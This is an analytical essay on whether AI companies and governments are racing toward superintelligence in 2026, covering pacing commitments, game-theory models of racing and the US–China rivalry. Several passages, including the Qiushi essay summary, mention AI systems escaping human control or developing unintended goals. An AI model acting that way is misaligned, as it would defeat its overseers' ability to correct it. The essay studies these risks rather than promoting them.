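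The other reason is that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research. If it delays a popular new model and moves 20,000 chips from customers to experiments, it increases its research computing by half. A rival that released its model on time would have more customers but fewer chips left for research.

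Keeping a model internal can also slow a company down, because it loses revenue that would have paid for more chips and learns less about how the model fails in ordinary use. Over a few months, the computing power it saves by not serving customers probably matters more than the lost revenue, but over several years the revenue might matter more. Companies have a commercial reason to release a model as soon as it can make money. A company that kept its best models internal for years, and used them mainly to build better ones, would therefore look more like it was racing to superintelligence than one that sold everything it made.

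### What changed after the calls for pacing

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis endorsed slower development in September 2026, but TechRadar pointed out in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that none of them had named a frontier model that would be delayed as a result. The table lists some of what OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have disclosed most, did between then and early December.

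| When | Release or commitment | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI promises to withhold further scaling "as needed" | None until OpenAI decides there is a need |
| September | Anthropic commits to independent evaluators | Could delay a model if evaluators find a problem |
| By late November | OpenAI adopts stricter safety requirements | Could delay releases |
| By late November | Anthropic reveals that it delayed the start of one model's training to improve security | Slowed one model |
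| 19 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public | Brings in money that could pay for more computing power |
| By early December | OpenAI follows GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra | Stronger models keep arriving |

Anthropic's delayed training run matters most because it delayed a model's development as well as its release. The other commitments may turn out to matter, but they let a company slow down without requiring it to slow by any particular amount. Ordinary competition would explain the new releases, and could also explain most of the commitments, which require little sacrifice and reassure customers and regulators.

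Three months is a short time in which to judge whether a company has changed course. A model released in November was probably in development before September, so even a sincere change might have had little visible effect yet. The start dates and sizes of the training runs planned for 2027 would be a better test, but companies seldom publish them.

On 25 November, Amodei accused other AI executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. Anthropic could meet the standard he applied to his rivals by limiting how much of its own research it hands over to Claude.

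### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

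*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Nate Soares, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, both signed. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take AI Impacts' survey, also signed.

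People who disagree this much probably signed for different reasons. Soares objects to anyone building superintelligence, while Verdon dislikes regulation and may fear that Anthropic will use it to gain power. Even the lobbying charge can appeal to both sides. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills. An accelerationist could instead sign because Anthropic supports such laws at all. Some signers also have business interests in the outcome. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The range of signers shows that distrust of Anthropic is broad, but it doesn't make the accusations more accurate.

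The signers wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges, but Anthropic announced the February change in a long public post explaining its reasons. They are right that the new policy is weaker on the point that matters most to them, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. Their claim that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI fits its heavy use of Claude in research, although the company says it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did. The organisers added in their announcement that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. If so, it has a commercial reason to pursue something it warns about.

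The statement's introduction also describes Anthropic's rivals as racing to build superintelligence. The signers single out Anthropic because it calls itself a safety company, so their complaint is about hypocrisy as well as speed. A company that had never promised to pause would not be safer than Anthropic just because it had no such promise to break.

Amodei had answered much of this criticism four weeks earlier, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. They included the Mythos delay and strict bioweapons safeguards, which he said competitors sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. He conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. But Constantin reports that he was proud of its record and argued that Anthropic could raise industry standards only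 by staying at the frontier.

That argument is an answer to the charge that Anthropic takes no costly precautions, but it is also an admission that Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals, and even a very careful company with this strategy must speed up when they do. Some of the nine decisions could also have commercial motives, because hospitals and banks may prefer to buy AI from the company with the best reputation for safety. The statement did not put investors off at first. The next day, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial share sale on record.

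## Can companies end up racing when none of them wants to?

If every company speeds up whenever its rivals do, as Anthropic's strategy requires, they can all end up going faster than any of them wants. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens and what it would take to stop it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a simple model of two countries that also works for two companies. Each company either takes care or hurries. Suppose the first to build AGI gets 10 points and the other gets 2. If both choose the same speed, they are equally likely to win, but a company that hurries against a careful rival wins three times out of four. If either hurries, both lose points for the danger this creates.

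Here are the results if the danger costs each company 1 point. Each cell gives Larch's expected points, then Alder's.

| | Alder takes care | Alder hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch takes care** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Larch hurries** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Alder takes care, Larch gets 7 by hurrying and 6 by taking care. If Alder hurries, Larch gets 5 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. Larch therefore hurries whatever it expects Alder to do. Alder does the same, so they get 5 each when they could have had 6 each by taking care. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet.

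Now suppose the danger costs each company 3 points.

| | Alder takes care | Alder hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch takes care** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Larch hurries** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Larch now does best by copying Alder. This is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each goes after a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. Each company would take care if it were sure the other would too. If they aren't sure, they may both hurry and get 3 points each. An outsider who saw them hurrying couldn't tell which game they were playing.

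### When trust is enough

In the stag hunt, an agreement to take care needs no penalties, because a company would lose a point by breaking it. Larch also doesn't have to be certain that Alder will take care. With these numbers, taking care is the better choice if Larch thinks Alder is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, and inspectors could give it that much confidence. Larch needs less trust when the danger is greater. If the danger subtracted 10 points, Larch would take care even if it thought Alder was only 20% likely to.

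In the prisoner's dilemma, Larch gains a point by cheating even when it trusts Alder completely, so inspections can't sustain the agreement unless cheating is penalized. A fine of more than 1 point would stop Larch from cheating when Alder takes care, and a fine of more than 2 would make taking care Larch's best choice whatever Alder did.

The threat of retaliation can deter cheating in place of a fine if the companies choose their speed again every year. Suppose Alder takes care until it catches Larch cheating, and hurries every year after that. If Larch cheats and AGI arrives that year, Larch expects 7 points instead of the 6 it would expect without cheating. If AGI doesn't arrive, both companies hurry from then on and Larch expects 5. Ignoring any profits along the way, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive that year. An agreement could last for years and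 then collapse once the companies think AGI is close.

Executives who say they would welcome a joint pause could be playing either game, because both companies prefer joint care to a race in both tables. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gladly sign an agreement to pause, though it would then be tempted to break it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Hassabis and Amodei favoured a joint pause at Davos, and that Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

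### Which game are the companies playing?

A post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of losing control of the AI, and q the chance of losing control. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and holding back is worth nothing. A company that trusts its rival will hold back if

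q > W / (W + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk of losing control passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%. At 25%, he would be in a stag hunt if he thought catastrophe was more than three times as bad as winning is good.

A reader replied that an executive might gain as much from winning as they would lose from doom, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age, which would put the threshold at 50%. Comparing building with not building is also a problem, because companies mostly choose between going faster and going slower. An executive who puts the total risk at 25% but thinks hurrying adds only 0.1 percentage points could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

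Small changes in the assumed payoffs can change whether racing is the best choice. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a standard prisoner's dilemma between two powers, in which racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 3. They then argue that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They therefore lower the value of racing alone to 3, the same as joint restraint, so racing is no longer the better choice against a rival that holds back.

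It also matters whether a second hurried project adds to the danger. In the tables, one hurried project creates all of it, so Larch has little reason to hold back once Alder has started hurrying. If each hurried project added half of the danger, there would be no stag hunt. Whatever its rival did, a company would do best to hurry if the total danger took away less than 4 points, and to take care if it took away more.

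Companies may also race when racing isn't in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are hurrying is no evidence of what is inside. If Grace is right, better evidence of the danger could lead companies to slow down out of self-interest, without a treaty.

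### Racing to the precipice

The payoff tables give companies only two speeds, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. A team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

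Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by a lead of L and chooses safety level s. The follower can respond in two ways:

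- **Let the leader win.** The leader succeeds with probability s, which the follower values at 1 − e, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** To do this, the follower must drop its own safety just below s − L. It then succeeds with a probability of almost s − L, so that is roughly what it expects.

The follower overtakes if s − L is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

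s = L/e, or 1 if L/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8 at enmity 0.5, the follower would expect a payoff of 0.4 from letting the leader win and almost 0.5 from overtaking. When the leader's safety level is 0.6, the follower expects 0.3 either way, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

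| Leader's lead | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Neither team wants this. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. The leader gives up safety only because the follower would otherwise overtake it by giving up more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to share any enormous profits they make from AI. Such a promise could make losing less bad, which would have much the same effect as lower enmity.

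### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
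| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting precautions does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race.

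Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A follower that knows the size of the gap also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". This isn't a sound argument against inspections, because teams in the model choose only once and can't react to what they learn afterward.

In the model, a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, but the enmity figure alone doesn't show how bad that is. Suppose an executive rates winning at 100 points, a rival's success at 80 and everyone's death at −900. Losing is then 20 points worse than winning, out of the 1,000 points between the best outcome and the worst, so enmity is only 0.02, and a lead of 0.02 is enough for complete safety. Leaders who think a disaster would kill them too should therefore cut precautions only when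 the race is nearly tied, unless they dread a rival's success almost as much as death. The paper leaves out laws, customers who avoid careless companies, precautions that take no time, and teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### What later models change

Later models make different assumptions about who suffers in a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only developers that skip safety procedures are at risk. This assumption fits a faulty product better than a superintelligence that nobody can control. In other models, companies can watch each other and change course.

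*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can be stable, as in a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that risks that build up over time can make cooperation possible.

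Firms that care only about profit will accept a lot of danger. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 4% if both move no faster than safety research. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms are better off at the slower pace only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 6% a year. Firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower level of risk.

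Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. "Racing to Ruin" models two firms that can't restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes far past the point where the danger outweighs the profit. If they take long enough to find out, both may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection can backfire at middling levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

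The economist Li Gan has tried to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes the labs 18 months when they race and 69 months under a rule that binds all three. Gan assumed the 18 months, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the labs' desire to win until the model reproduced it.

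In Gan's model, each lab races partly because it bears only a share of the danger it creates, and partly because it wants the commercial prize for coming first. The prize explains 65% of the added catastrophe risk if that risk is 75% at full speed, and 44% if it is 25%. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this improves safety much less than a common rule would. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, but actual open releases are late and incomplete.

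There is some evidence that people behave as these models predict. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. The result suggests that people who are losing a race are the most likely to cut corners, though playing a game in an experiment is very different from running a frontier company.

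### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders both used a version of this argument, which Katja Grace described in TIME in 2023 as the fear that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will take the lead. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more carefully than they would.
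3. If we take part, we are more likely to build it first.
4. Therefore, the world is safer if we take part.

The argument that a safer company should join the race holds only if its joining leaves the other companies about as careful as before. Suppose Alder, working alone, would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and Larch could do it with a 10% risk. If Larch joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds 5 points to the risk of each, the overall risk stays at 20%. If it adds 10 points, the overall risk rises to 25%.

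The argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much more careful than its rivals and puts little pressure on them. It supports staying in a crowded race better than starting a new one, since if one of five competitors leaves, the other four may hardly slow down. It is weakest for the leading company, because the others are trying to catch up with it.

Every company can use the argument at once. If each puts its own risk at 10% and its rivals' at 20%, they will all stay in the race, though they can't all be right. By staying in, each also helps make the argument's first premise true for the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because a rival that sees you race will conclude that it must race too. They were writing in 2025, mainly about states, and thought no real AGI race had begun. They take no position on what to do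 about a rival that is certain to race regardless. AI companies were much closer to that situation by late 2026, but several of their leaders had publicly asked for a slower pace, so it is hard to believe that all of them would race regardless.

A defender of the first premise can point to the number of possible builders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides what happens to everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Adding a careful developer does not lower that figure. The careful developer would have to finish first and then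 stop the others from building theirs, which would give one company a lot of power.

### Is a reluctant racer racing deliberately?

A company that chooses to cut its safety testing because a rival did is racing deliberately, even if reluctantly, but the pressure may lessen the blame. It is like a lorry driver who speeds because his competitors do, and who would lose his contracts if he slowed down.

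How much the pressure excuses the driver depends on what he has done about it. His reluctance is believable if he campaigns for speed cameras that would catch him too, but not if he campaigns against them. A company in a stag hunt has few excuses for inaction, because it could fairly easily state when it would slow down and let outsiders check that it had. In a prisoner's dilemma those steps aren't enough, but the company can still support penalties that would apply to itself. Every company also adds to the pressure on its rivals, so none can blame the race entirely on others.

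Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, doubts that reluctant racers understand their own motives. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) writes that "sincere worry is thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest", and that people deceive themselves about how well they balance the two. He also rejects the idea of getting AGI into "the right hands", because everyone, including himself, has the same conflict. His theory is hard to disprove, since any statement of concern could be self-deception. But it gives good reason to be suspicious of the replaceability argument's second premise, because people are poor judges of whether they are more responsible than their rivals.

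### Tegmark's two camps

In 2025, shortly after his Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, Max Tegmark divided people who worry about AI safety into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think someone will build it anyway. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because its members expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark says he invited the head of every US frontier company to sign the call for a ban, and that none did.

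He also observed that Camp A tends to favour self-regulation, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. That distinction fits less well in 2026, since Amodei belongs to Camp A by Tegmark's test but has called for binding rules.

One reader replied that people should try for global coordination, prepare for a world without it, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. This is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, but it fits neither of Tegmark's two camps. Tegmark could answer that, until there is an agreement, someone with this view will act like a member of Camp A except in how hard they work to reach that agreement.

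An OpenAI employee who declined to sign wrote that nobody has agreed on what counts as working on superintelligence, and that a ban would probably drive development into secrecy. Other readers worried that people would become more stubborn once they had been sorted into sides, as Americans have over climate change. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, another reply, also calls the division counterproductive. Tegmark's defenders answered that the two strategies would have very different results, and that treating them as one movement hides this.

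### Technologies that people have held back

Much of this argument matters in practice only if slowing down is possible. In her December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace argued that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing down too quickly. Many of them were willing to attempt the enormous task of making superintelligence safe, but thought it unrealistic to persuade people not to build it yet.

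Grace points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Biologists paused some early recombinant DNA experiments while they worked out rules. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between countries. People can also coordinate without a world government. Grace jokes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost nobody would benefit from it. If company leaders came to see uncontrolled superintelligence the same way, they wouldn't need inspectors to stop them from building it.

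Grace lists several objections, including one from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that campaigns for a slowdown would mainly discourage the most careful companies and leave the reckless ones in front. This objection is a serious problem for moral pressure on individual companies, but much less serious for rules that bind them all.

Her examples are also easier cases than AI. A country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, whereas a company with the best AI model gains customers within weeks. Nuclear weapons, also on her list, are a closer comparison because they quickly give their owners a large advantage. Several governments built them despite the danger, and later agreed to limit their numbers and spread.

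## Is there a race with China, and does it justify speed?

US officials reason about China much as AI companies reason about each other. On 8 September 2026, Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause and added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," Curi and colleagues reported. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Donald Trump told reporters he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

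### Washington's case for staying ahead

Trump was blunter after the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month. He said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared predictions of disaster from AI with global warming, which he has called a hoax (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). But a majority of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly in three of the four polls that Hendrix (2026) breaks down by party in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

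The US government was competing with China long before the argument over pacing. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which aimed to win "the global AI competition" partly by exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Trump has also argued against state laws by warning that China would "easily catch us" without a single federal standard, NDTV reported in *'Overregulation Threatening AI'*. He called off signing an order under which developers would have voluntarily submitted models for review up to 90 days before release, and the South China Morning Post quotes him as saying it "could have been a blocker". But his officials will hold back a single company when they see a security reason, as they did in June when they made Anthropic restrict Fable.

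It has become hard to tell from official documents whether the US government wants superintelligence, because in September the administration renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI. In *Lead the World in SI*, the White House promises to maintain "SI dominance", meaning dominance in AI of every kind.

Company leaders helped spread the China argument. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones could not. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, praised the Action Plan by pointing to "this very fierce competition going with China", according to Fox Business. Even in his essay in favour of slowing down, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Some of these companies used China to argue for lighter rules, and they now hear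 the same argument from a government that won't help them slow down.

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. China is racing to build superintelligence.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. China would not slow down if the United States did.
4. Arriving second would be worse than arriving hastily.
5. Therefore, the United States should not slow down.

### What China is aiming at

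In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab advises anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI to ask what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

Some Chinese companies want superintelligence, or something close to it. Alibaba's chief executive has named it as the ultimate goal. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Someone who expects machines to stop at roughly human ability has less reason to fear them or to think that the first country to build them will rule the world.

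The Chinese state talks mostly about putting AI to use, in ways that don't require superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported. In the same speech he offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries.

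But a government can subsidise applications and pursue AGI at the same time. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group that studies China, argues that the Communist Party cares a good deal about AGI, because the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that leading state-funded institutes were looking for routes to AGI other than large language models. In 2017, the Chinese term for AGI could still be read as meaning only "general-purpose AI". But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that China's latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks.

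In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) on governing AI. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is one sentence in a long essay, in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes and attacks on power grids, but the journal kept it in an extract published eleven days later.

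Since its ruling party printed this warning, China is at least aware of the danger. But Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down, and instead asks governments to leave industry room to experiment, to set safety red lines and to keep AI under human control. It is also hard to know how far one essay reflects the leadership's plans.

Taken together, this is good evidence that some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence and that the state wants AGI, but weak evidence of a national crash programme to build superintelligence before the Americans do, which is what talk of a race usually implies.

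### How far behind China is

Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". In April 2026 Bessent described a lead of only a few months, which the Miami Herald called "barely a lead at all" in *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The size of the gap depends on whether one compares the models or the resources used to build them.

| Measure | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
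| Overall ranking of models, summer 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 | Artificial Analysis, cited by Zhou Li |
| Exploiting software flaws | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos | Anthropic |
| Largest data centres | About 7% of the capacity of the world's largest | Epoch AI |
| Chipmaking | "Probably many years behind" | Bessent, November 2026 |

The ranking comes from a Chinese-language essay by Zhou Li, *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), which argues that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. The ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out the stronger ones that American companies keep private. The hacking result takes those private models into account. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, and Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 by late September, so on that one skill China was about seven months behind what an American company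 had in private.

The gap is much wider in hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If computing power at the frontier quadruples every year, that fourteenfold gap amounts to nearly two years of growth. Epoch AI compared two sites rather than two countries, and a developer can spread work over several data centres, but Bessent's remarks also suggest a hardware gap. He told CNBC that China had ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips it may legally buy while it tries to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

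Chinese models stay close to American ones with much less hardware because their developers use chips efficiently, learn from published research and can train on the answers that American models give. The developers have also rented computing power in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November. Some of this is the strategy of a fast follower, which lets someone else pay for the expensive first attempt and then copies what worked. A fast follower can stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead. It also slows down to some extent when the leader does, because it has less to copy.

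That may change. If AI takes over AI research, a company with a good model can make its own discoveries, as Zhipu hopes to. Chips would then matter even more, because they determine how many automated researchers a company can run. A Chinese laboratory with an equally good model but a fourteenth of the computing power could run about a fourteenth as many. It would probably fall further behind unless it used them much better or stole its rivals' results.

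The administration can't consistently claim that America is far ahead and that it can't slow down, because a large lead would give it time to slow down for a while. If America leads by only a few months, a long slowdown would lose the lead, but a slowdown of a few months might not.

### Whether China would slow down

Beijing angrily dismissed the American calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", Collins (2026) reported in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" served no one's interests. Amodei had presented Chinese success as a danger to the world, so Guo may have been objecting to more than the slower pace. We can't tell from his response how China would answer an offer that treated it as a partner.

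*We Mustn't Let Silicon Valley's "AI Brake" Talk Scare Us* (2026), a commentary that circulated in Chinese a few days earlier, attacks slowing down more directly. The business site Huxiu republished it from a social media account. It calls a slowdown an "asymmetric brake" because a leader can slow down and keep its place, while a pursuer that slows down never catches up. It also describes outside audits and compulsory safety standards as ways for the leader to write its advantage into law, as it argues happened with semiconductors. It recommends that China do safety work more thoroughly than others but use it as a capability rather than as a brake.

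Whether a slowdown would favor one country depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose American models are eight months ahead. If both countries halve their speed, Chinese companies will need sixteen months to reach today's American level, and they will still be behind when they get there. But if both countries agree to stop at a certain level of capability until researchers know how to control anything stronger, American companies will reach that level first and wait while Chinese companies catch up. China would benefit from such an agreement, so the United States would be the one to object. Trump has already objected to slowing down, saying that people who want brakes are trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

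Chinese officials seem to share some of the fears behind pacing. Policymakers have been preparing for AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Beijing has also published a safety framework, in which it warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating" trend. She wants both countries to slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

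Xi has publicly been more supportive of joint AI rules than Trump. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But a country that is behind in AI has little to lose by praising restraint, and Xi has not offered to slow Chinese companies down.

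The two governments nevertheless held their first AI dialogue in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The White House also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. None of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI. Neither government has made the other a definite offer, so Bessent's claim that China won't pause remains untested. Jacob Coxon had no better evidence for thinking it "should be easy" to agree on mutual slowing.

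### A fiction that could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence was largely untrue, because there was little evidence in Chinese policy of a sprint to build it. He worried more that the story could become self-fulfilling, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warned, since American limits on China's chip supply gave it more reason to hurry.

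Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap". US intelligence had forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961 it had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was even lower, and the United States was ahead. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had built more land-based missiles than the Americans.

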